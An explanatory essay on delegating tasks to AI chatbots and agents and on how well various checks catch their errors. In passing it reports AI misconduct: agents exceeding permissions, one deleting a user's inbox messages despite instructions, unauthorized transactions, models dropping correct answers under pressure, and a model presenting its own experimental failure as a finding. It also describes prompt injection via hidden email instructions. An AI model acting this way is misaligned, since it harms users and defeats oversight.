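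A chatbot's notice is probably even easier to ignore than a security warning, which usually interrupts people and makes them choose. The notice sits under the text box and requires no response. Changing its color might attract attention for a while, but users still couldn't tell which answers to check. They would learn more from a notice that appeared only with riskier answers, such as those stating a rare fact the model had not looked up.

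Warnings within the answers could work this way, but they have become rare. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that, across several generations of language models, the share of answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Many of the lost disclaimers may have been stock phrases that people had already learned to skip.

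If a company warns users only about risky answers, they may assume that an answer without a warning is safe. The students in Skitka's experiment made this mistake when their automated aid failed to alert them to a problem. The company would therefore also need to tell users how many errors its warnings miss.

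## When do guides advise handing a task to AI?

Delegating means giving an AI system a whole task and judging the result, which is a bigger decision than whether to believe one answer. Popular guides mostly recommend it when little is at stake, the result is easy to check, the user knows the subject, and the user can undo whatever the AI does. All four conditions hold for a party invitation, but they may all fail for a tax return in a foreign country.

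Many tasks meet some conditions and not others. A lawyer can check a contract in her own field but can't undo it once her client has signed. A tourist can't easily check a restaurant tip before dinner, but a bad meal does little harm. In January 2026, Mollick suggested weighing some of these considerations by counting hours.

### Mollick's equation

In *Management as AI superpower*, published on One Useful Thing, Mollick bases the decision to hand a task to AI on three quantities: the time a person would need to do the task alone (H), the chance that the AI's work is acceptable on a given attempt (p), and the time it takes to write the request, wait for the result and evaluate it (A).

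Suppose someone tries the AI once and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. They always spend A hours on the AI attempt, and with probability 1 − p they spend another H hours doing the task themselves. Their average is A + (1 − p)H hours instead of H, so delegating saves an average of pH − A hours.

Delegating saves time only if the AI's probability of success (p) is greater than A/H, where A is the time spent on overhead such as checking and H is the time the task takes a person. In one of Mollick's examples, a task takes an hour to do and half an hour to check. The person breaks even if the AI succeeds half the time, and saves an average of only 24 minutes per task if it succeeds 90% of the time. On a ten-hour task with three hours of overhead, they break even at 30%. Long tasks can be worth handing over at lower success rates, but models also tend to fail at them more often.

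Mollick took his figures from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into test tasks, and other experts compared the AI's version with the professional's without knowing which was which. Mollick put H at seven hours and p at 72%, the average for two versions of GPT-5.2, and said checking took an hour. If A is one hour, the formula gives a saving of 4.0 hours, but Mollick wrote that people would save three, which implies about two hours of overhead.

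The paper probably explains the difference. Its experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess one, not an hour. With those numbers and a 72% success rate, the saving is 3.0 hours.

The result depends heavily on the model. By the paper's calculations, an expert who tried GPT-4o once on each task would have lost about an hour per task, because it matched the professionals so rarely that most of the time spent checking its work was wasted. GPT-5 would have saved about three-quarters of an hour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives a later score of 84.9%, which would raise the saving to 3.9 hours. These are all estimates from averages, and nobody timed professionals doing the same work with and without the AI.

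### What counts as success

The 72% is the share of comparisons in which a judge ranked the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. It doesn't measure how often the work was free of serious error, because the AI and the professional may both have made a mistake, or the judge may have missed one. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) quotes a judge who praised one result as an exciting leap in quality but still found minor errors. The 72% also includes ties. Clear wins made up 49.8% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 60.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

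AI work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3% that were "catastrophic". That category covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

If GPT-5.2's losses were similar, about 8% of all its work would be bad or worse and about 0.8% would be catastrophic. Someone who only needed usable work could put p at around 92% rather than 72%. But if an uncaught catastrophic mistake wastes 1,000 hours, or the equivalent in money, a 0.8% chance of one means an average of eight hours lost per task, which is more than the seven hours it takes to do the task by hand. The paper acknowledges that its estimates leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

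GDPval's tasks also came with unusually clear instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Mollick advises writing the AI a brief, like a film director's shot list or an architect's statement of design intent. He says it should explain the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the AI's authority, what a finished result looks like, and what the AI should check before reporting back.

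Even so, p can be much lower in a particular workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's standards for employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

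Mollick's equation is too pessimistic when p is zero. It predicts that delegating only wastes time, but people often repair a draft instead of starting again. If a seven-hour task needs two hours of overhead and three hours of repairs, the person still saves two hours. Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

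### Errors that get past the user

The equation assumes that the user recognizes every piece of bad work. If their check catches only 70% of it, they redo fewer tasks and so appear to save more time. With H at seven hours, p at 72% and A at one hour, the apparent saving rises from 4.0 to 4.6 hours, but the user accepts bad work on 8.4% of all tasks.

The last column below assumes that each piece of bad work the user accepts eventually costs 20 hours, for example in corrections and apologies.

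| Bad work the check catches | Apparent saving per task | Tasks ending in accepted bad work | Saving after counting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 hours | 0% | 4.0 hours |
| 90% | 4.2 hours | 2.8% | 3.7 hours |
| 70% | 4.6 hours | 8.4% | 2.9 hours |
| None | 6.0 hours | 28% | 0.4 hours |

The employee who checks AI results least carefully appears to save the most time, so a manager who compares employees by hours saved could end up rewarding that person. The harm may also fall on someone else, such as a client who acts on a wrong figure.

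### When a check is worth its time

The same approach can show when to check at all. Let q be the chance that the work is bad, c the share of bad work that a check catches, C the hours the check takes, and L the hours lost by using bad work. Without a check, the user loses qL hours on average. With one, they spend C hours, redo the task when they catch a problem, and still suffer the errors they miss, for a total of C + qcH + q(1 − c)L. The check is worth its time when

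C < qc(L − H).

The formula includes H because a user who catches bad work then has to do the task themselves. If they can repair the work instead, the repair time replaces H. The formula also assumes that they never waste more time by rejecting good work.

If 28% of the AI's work is bad, an hour-long check that catches 70% of bad work on a seven-hour task saves time on average when using bad work would waste more than about 12 hours. A five-minute check that catches only 30% saves time when using bad work would waste more than about eight hours. If the AI improves until only 2% of its work is bad, these thresholds rise to about 78 and 21 hours. Someone using a better model can reasonably drop a slow check on routine work and keep a quick one, but a slow check is still worthwhile where a mistake could waste months.

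The guides' four rules affect different parts of this calculation. Low stakes and reversible actions reduce L, and easy checking reduces C. Expertise raises c, because an expert recognizes more errors, and Mollick argues that it also raises p, because an expert gives better instructions. His evidence is an experimental class of mostly executive MBA students who tried to create a startup in four days. Few had ever coded. He estimated that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester, and credited their experience in management and in their own fields. The class had no comparison group of inexperienced students using the same tools, so we can't tell how much that experience contributed.

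Expertise also reduces H, though, so the equation can favor delegation most strongly for beginners, who are more likely to miss a serious error. If an expert needs three hours for a task and a beginner needs 20, then with p at 72% and two hours of overhead, delegating saves the expert about ten minutes and the beginner more than 12 hours. A reader who runs a software business alone wrote in a comment on One Useful Thing that, after 20 years in infrastructure engineering, he catches the AI's mistakes in that field in seconds but takes far longer to evaluate its marketing copy.

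Another reader objected to treating all of this time as overhead. Explaining a task and judging the result often made them rethink the plan, which was useful in itself. That rethinking matters little for a routine report, but it may be the most valuable part of working on a business strategy.

### Agents that send, spend and delete

An agent can act before the user has checked anything. Mollick gave a mild example in his July 2026 guide in One Useful Thing. He asked ChatGPT and Claude to prepare for a seminar he was teaching and to answer outstanding messages about it. Claude drafted a reply, but ChatGPT sent one because he had previously given it permission to send email on his behalf. He called this his own fault.

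The user had authorized everything ChatGPT did. He had allowed it to send email earlier, without this message in mind, and the setting stayed on after he stopped thinking about it. Users who grant a permission for one job should withdraw it afterwards, or at least review their permissions before starting the next job.

Mollick recommends keeping approval on for anything that "sends, spends, or deletes", though he says users can relax other settings once they understand the system's mistakes. Approval also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email or a web page. An agent that reads "forward this person's files to me" may obey it. Companies have made their models more resistant to this but haven't solved it. Mollick also limits what his agent can reach by connecting it to only a non-private part of his Google Drive.

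Approval worked as intended when Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It came up with a service for equipment sales reps. Just before the project affected anyone else, it asked whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments. Mollick stopped it and asked for a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.

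Microsoft's note on Copilot warns about irreversible actions, which is consistent with Mollick's advice. OpenAI's marketing piece *GPT-6 Astra* is more encouraging. It tells users they can delegate "with greater confidence" and cites a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra still made some unauthorized transactions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, even with instructions about when to ask, so users have good reason to keep requiring approval for spending.

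A permission setting that the software enforces is safer than telling an agent in the chat to ask first, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

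### Do people read what they approve?

Approval protects people only if they refuse the wrong actions. In August 2026, Yan tested whether they do, with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

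Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the ten actions an AI model had flagged for review, which included all seven unnecessary ones. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission system | Average requests per person | Unnecessary actions approved when asked | Unnecessary actions blocked overall |
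|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Yan didn't measure whether people read the requests. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each, long enough to read a short description. They distinguished between the actions, allowing 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the others. Approval of the unnecessary actions ranged from 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals may have been sensible, since plenty of people would want an assistant to confirm their flight. The 35% approval rate for permanently deleting an old work timesheet is harder to explain. The simulation couldn't touch anyone's real accounts, so people may have been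 less careful than they would be in real use.

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they had put off most of the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions when the agent asked. It's unclear why they approved more than the others, but they may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst actions. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random, and the difference from the AI-screened group wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three systems, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a system protects them.

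A "never" rule blocks an action even when the user is tired. None of the study's tasks required reading bank transactions or private messages, so participants could have forbidden both without blocking any task. Deletion is a harder choice because some necessary actions also involved deleting something. A user could forbid whatever the current task doesn't need and save "ask" for actions that could be right or wrong.

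Specialists face similar pressures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed people who work in software, found that how closely they monitor agents depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, and practical limits such as time and fatigue. They also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. The paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user.

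A reader of Mollick's July guide argued in the comments on One Useful Thing that approval is only an interruption, and that people soon get used to it and click "allow". Yan's results support part of this criticism, though requiring approval for every action still blocked more than the alternatives did. An 11-minute session can't show what happens after months of requests, but the earlier research on computer security warnings suggests that attention would fall.

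### Losing the ability to judge

Mollick had already worried in the wizards essay that people who delegate to AI won't learn to judge the results. His MBA students had learned to recognize a bad financial model or medical report through years of work, much of it before they could hand such work to AI. In the comments on One Useful Thing, a university teacher raised the same concern about younger students.

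The teacher had noticed that students were summarizing their reading better than a few years earlier, but their analysis was often shallow and their marks were about the same. The teacher cautioned that this was an anecdote and could have other causes, such as better writing software or differences between year groups. A coach who had worked with managers for more than 17 years wrote that new managers struggle most with evaluating work they didn't do themselves. In Anthropic's interviews, lack of expertise was the most common obstacle to checking. Both support the idea that judging requires experience, but neither shows that people who already have a skill lose it by delegating.

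The loss would be hard to notice if it did happen, because the person would seem to be getting better at using AI. In the table of missed errors, someone whose catch rate falls from 90% to 70% accepts three times as much bad work, but their apparent time saving rises from 4.2 to 4.6 hours.

Some mistakes also take direct experience to recognize. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who has run such experiments would suspect the setup, but someone who has only read about them might repeat the finding.

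However, people can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves. Epoch also found that Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic, and most readers can see that a chart is cluttered without having designed one. People can let a skill like drawing charts by hand lapse if they can still recognize a bad chart. The skills most worth practising are the ones they need to catch errors that aren't obvious.

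If AI saves three hours per task, as Mollick estimates, someone who keeps doing one task in ten by hand gives up only 18 minutes per task on average. They can also have the AI do the tasks they do by hand and compare the results, which gives them a current estimate of p for their own work.

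## Which checks do guides recommend, and which of them find errors?

OpenAI and Anthropic tell users to open the pages a chatbot cites. Bergstrom and West teach students to look for other sources, and Microsoft tells people to ask a professional if Copilot Health contradicts their doctor. Users can also ask the chatbot whether it is sure, or ask a second chatbot the same question. How well any of these checks works depends largely on how independent it is of the first answer, because a check can't find an error if the cause of the error also affects the check.

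### Opening the cited source

To check a citation, a reader opens the link, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. This catches sources that don't exist and real sources that don't support the claim. It misses claims that accurately repeat a bad source, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot ignored a better one.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured both unsupported claims and missing papers in a research agent built on a very small model. In one of its best setups, about 42% of the cited claims had no support in the source. The agent also found only about 40% of the papers that human authors had cited. Leading chatbots should do better, but a reader who only opened the links would not find out about the missing papers.

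Asking a chatbot for sources works as a check only if the reader opens them, and it can do harm if they don't. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people felt more confident when an AI's answers came with sources.

Reading the source helps people find errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

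| What people could see | Average time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI's explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 98% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because the people who saw the AI's explanation accepted almost every answer and most of the answers were right. But they missed more than half of the errors. The whole article was most useful for checking lists and summaries, where a few paragraphs may leave out something important.

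The third group thought a different AI was checking the answers, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers told it to justify each answer, though sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead. The experiment shows how persuasive a check can be even when it isn't independent, although a more neutral prompt might have helped people more.

### Searching elsewhere and recalculating

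Lateral reading means leaving the answer to look for other sources. Searching for the question works better than searching for the chatbot's claim, which tends to bring up pages that repeat it. Lateral reading can reveal that the chatbot relied on a poor or outdated page, but it fails when many pages share the same mistake. Google's executive defended the false figure about Gouda by saying that several websites had it, but websites often copy one another. An AI summary at the top of the search results may also draw on the page that misled the chatbot.

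There is little direct evidence on how well lateral reading works for chatbot answers. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about how critically people use AI. People with higher scores used more kinds of checks, used them more often, and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately. This correlation doesn't show which check helped, or whether careful people would have done better anyway. The main argument for lateral reading is that it relies on sources independent of the chatbot.

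Recalculating is often quicker. A user can add up a column again in a spreadsheet, or run the chatbot's code on a small example with a known answer. This catches wrong sums and code that doesn't work, but it can miss a correct calculation of the wrong thing.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example. A company wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. An analyst asks an AI how many "items" customers returned, and it answers five. The AI has counted every unit returned, but there were only two different products. Rerunning the code would produce the same answer. The analyst would find the mistake by looking at the returned orders, which fill two rows, one for each product, with quantities that add up to five.

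Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check AI-written work. The analysts often started with the steps the AI had taken. They checked whether the data made sense once they noticed a problem. Someone who sees no problem in the steps may therefore never look at the data, so checking a few rows is worthwhile even when the method seems fine.

### Asking the same chatbot again

A chatbot that reviews its own answer still has the same training and usually the same conversation in front of it. The review can also spoil a right answer. If a chatbot is right with probability a, and a review fixes a share f of its wrong answers but spoils a share b of its right ones, the review raises accuracy only when

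(1 − a)f > ab.

Suppose that asking a chatbot to review its answers makes 5% of the right ones wrong. If the chatbot starts at 50% accuracy, the review raises accuracy as long as it fixes more than 5% of the errors. At 95% accuracy, it has to fix more than 95% of them. Asking a chatbot to reconsider therefore becomes riskier as chatbots improve, unless they also get better at leaving right answers alone.

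A chatbot's review of its own answer works best when it can test the answer against explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to solve logic puzzles by finding a combination of true and false values that met a list of conditions. A proposed combination is easy to check even when finding one is hard. The models removed about 66% of their errors on average by reviewing their own answers, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

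When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of them but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. A user can reasonably ask a chatbot to check a wedding seating plan against each guest's requests. Asking it to check whether a great-uncle was born in 1911 is much less useful, because it has no rule to test the date against.

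Stronger models may also gain less from reviewing their work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggested that the errors strong models still make are harder to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found limited gains for models that already reason at length before answering.

"Are you sure?" is an even weaker check, because it gives the chatbot nothing specific to look for. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in two separate tests.

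| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten wrong answers but changed nine right ones to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it failed to correct 24 of its 31 wrong answers. Newer models may respond differently, and users can't easily tell which pattern a given chatbot follows.

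Arguing with a chatbot has a similar problem, because a user who talks it into agreeing hasn't learned who was right. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by showing them plausible arguments for wrong options on questions they had answered correctly. The prompts gave no sign that the user disagreed, so only the argument could change the answer. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4% of its correct answers, and the rates across all seven models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. The models' reasoning modes were switched off, and the rates might have been lower with them on.

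### Asking how confident it is

A user can also ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. This helps only if the chatbot reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added that rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795, which they took as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy.

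But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would have scored 13,800 by saying "100" every time, so Gemini's score isn't evidence that its stated confidence would help anyone find the 31 errors. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 but would have scored only 6,600 by saying "100" every time, so it must have been less confident on average when it was wrong. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Low stated confidence is a good reason to check an answer, but answers given with high confidence are still worth checking.

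### Asking a second model

A second chatbot, even one from another company, is a less independent check than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same public writing and the models often make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

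Suppose two chatbots each get 90% of four-option questions right, and a user believes them whenever they agree. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, about 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If the second chatbot instead failed on half of the questions the first got wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, almost 5% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, about 12 times the earlier rate.

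Adding more models doesn't solve this. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the Colombian law questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the user would have had to know which one. Unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time, since all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, but the models were unanimous on no more than a third of the questions.

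Large comparisons also show that different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, so it makes sense to check an answer with a chatbot from a different company. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models tested chose the same wrong answer.

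A second model can still help find possible errors in a long document. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A second review in the same conversation scored lowest of the ten review methods Song compared.

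This is weak evidence, because one person ran the experiment and the raw output of the same-model reviews no longer exists. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Fewer than three in ten of the problems GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real faults. Some false alarms were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist, so a user who accepted every correction could add errors to a sound document.

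When two chatbots disagree, the user has good reason to look the answer up, since at most one of them can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, and the user shouldn't count it as a second source.

### Experts and one's own knowledge

Experts' knowledge mostly comes from outside the chatbot, so they can catch mistakes that several models share. They can also notice what an answer leaves out, which someone checking it line by line may miss. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal rules cited in the models' written answers were correct. The others were the wrong rule or didn't exist, and a Colombian lawyer would have a good chance of noticing these errors.

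But even experts don't check everything. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check a paper's references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Someone who wants an expert to check the references should ask for that explicitly. It also helps to ask the expert the question before showing them the chatbot's answer, since experts are prone to automation bias too.

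The fastest check is to compare an answer with what one already knows. A nurse may notice at once that a dose is ten times too high. The check is more independent if she estimates the dose before reading the answer, because a plausible figure can influence her estimate. It misses errors about things she doesn't know. It can also make her reject a correct answer that surprises her, which she can guard against by looking the answer up.

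### Which claims to check first

Few people have time to check every claim in a long report. Suppose a report has 40 claims and two of them are false. A reader who checks n claims at random misses both false ones with probability

(40 − n)(39 − n) / (40 × 39).

If two of a report's 40 claims are false, a reader who checks five at random has a 24% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking 20 raises that chance to 76%, and reaching 95% takes 31 checks. Checking 20 claims finds both false ones only 24% of the time. Five random checks that find no errors are therefore poor evidence that the whole report is correct.

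Readers can prevent more harm by checking the most important claims first. Suppose five of the 40 claims support the report's main recommendation, and an error in one of those would do 20 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. If every claim is equally likely to be false, checking those five has the same 24% chance of finding an error as checking any other five. But it removes about 74% of the expected harm, compared with 12.5% for five claims chosen at random, if the reader recognizes and corrects every error in the claims they check.

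In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), some peer reviewers proposed checking the citations critical to a paper's argument themselves and leaving less important ones to AI. A reader can find the critical claims by asking, for each one, whether the conclusion would change if that claim were false.

Ideally, the reader would rank claims by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Errors are more likely in claims about rare facts.

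Random checks still have the advantage of indicating how many errors the rest of the report contains. A reader could check the five most important claims and then another five at random. If one of the random five is false, the reader has good reason to check the rest before relying on the report.

### When the user can't judge the answer

Checking is hardest for users who don't know the field, and they can't rely on how well an answer seems to address their question. Across the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested, those whose written answers were most relevant to the question tended to be less correct. One of the older models had the most relevant answers of all and was among the less accurate.

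People can check some things without expertise. The participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues weren't conservation specialists, but they caught about three-quarters of the errors when they could read the article. They only had to decide whether the article supported an answer, not whether the article was right. The articles were also written for the public, and a court ruling or medical paper would be harder to use.

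A tenant might ask a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. She can confirm that the law it cites exists, is still in force and says what the chatbot claims. She probably can't tell whether another law overrides it or a court has interpreted it differently. She can take those two questions to a housing adviser, who will need less time to answer them than to check the whole answer. If she can't reach anyone, she can at least avoid steps she can't undo, such as signing away her claim.

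A user might hope to become a better judge by using a chatbot more. A four-week experiment on news headlines gives some reason to doubt this, though summaries can easily overstate the result. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recruited 105 people for three sessions, two weeks apart, and analyzed the 67 who finished all three and passed the attention checks.

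In each session, people judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new headlines on their own. The chatbot raised accuracy on the headlines they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Readers could mistake the abstract's wording, a decline "by 15.3%", for a relative fall.

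The whole decline came from people increasingly accepting fake headlines as real. However, they made these judgments right after using the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still used to having help. Before they used it in each session, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week four than at the beginning of the study, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment also had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. People might have become bored with the task. Before the experiment, Rani and colleagues had also removed the headlines that the chatbot misjudged, so participants got little practice in catching its mistakes. Three sessions with a persuasive chatbot didn't appear to teach people to spot fake news, but the results don't establish that using one for a month makes people worse at it.

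## How do people act when a chatbot is wrong?

Most people who use chatbots have had no training in checking the answers. To see how these people respond to wrong answers, researchers have secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were correct and recorded who followed them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers in total. The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

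In Study 1, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having a chatbot therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was correct and lowered accuracy by 14 points (which Shaw and Nave round to 15) when it was wrong.

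The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they were already tempted to give. People without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it is an average over all the puzzles, including the many where people never opened the chat. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) mistakenly describes this average as the effect on people who consulted the AI. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did.

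Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although their overall accuracy was only about five points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without thinking.

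### When a faulty chatbot still helps

Even though this chatbot was wrong about half the time, it left people slightly better off on average. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability p, and its right and wrong answers affect people as they did in Study 1. Access to it raises accuracy when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8,

which is true when p is above about 36%. The rounded figures of 25 and 15 points give 37.5%. Someone who copied every answer would need a chatbot at least as accurate as they were, which here means 45.8%. The threshold is lower for the participants partly because they rejected some of the wrong answers.

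The gain is much larger with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 puzzles, people using it would solve about 227 more than they would alone among the 900 it got right, and about 14 fewer among the 100 it got wrong. Using it clearly makes sense for anyone who wants the highest score. But people would have avoided those 14 mistakes without the chatbot, and someone harmed by one of them may get no benefit from the 227 extra correct answers.

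The threshold stays the same when errors are more serious, as long as everyone has to answer and the chatbot's errors do no more harm than people's own. Outside a laboratory, people can leave a question unanswered or ask someone who knows. A person who would otherwise call a pharmacist should compare the chatbot with the pharmacist, not with their own guess.

The calculation also assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, but they would probably consult it more often and follow its advice more readily. That would increase both the gains from its right answers and the harm from its wrong ones.

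### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants a 30-second limit per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle. On the puzzle without it, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People under time pressure opened the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for people with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Those under time pressure who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. The first figure is well above what people achieved alone with no time limit. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

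Across the three studies, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Under time pressure, they found the right answer in only 6.2% of these cases.

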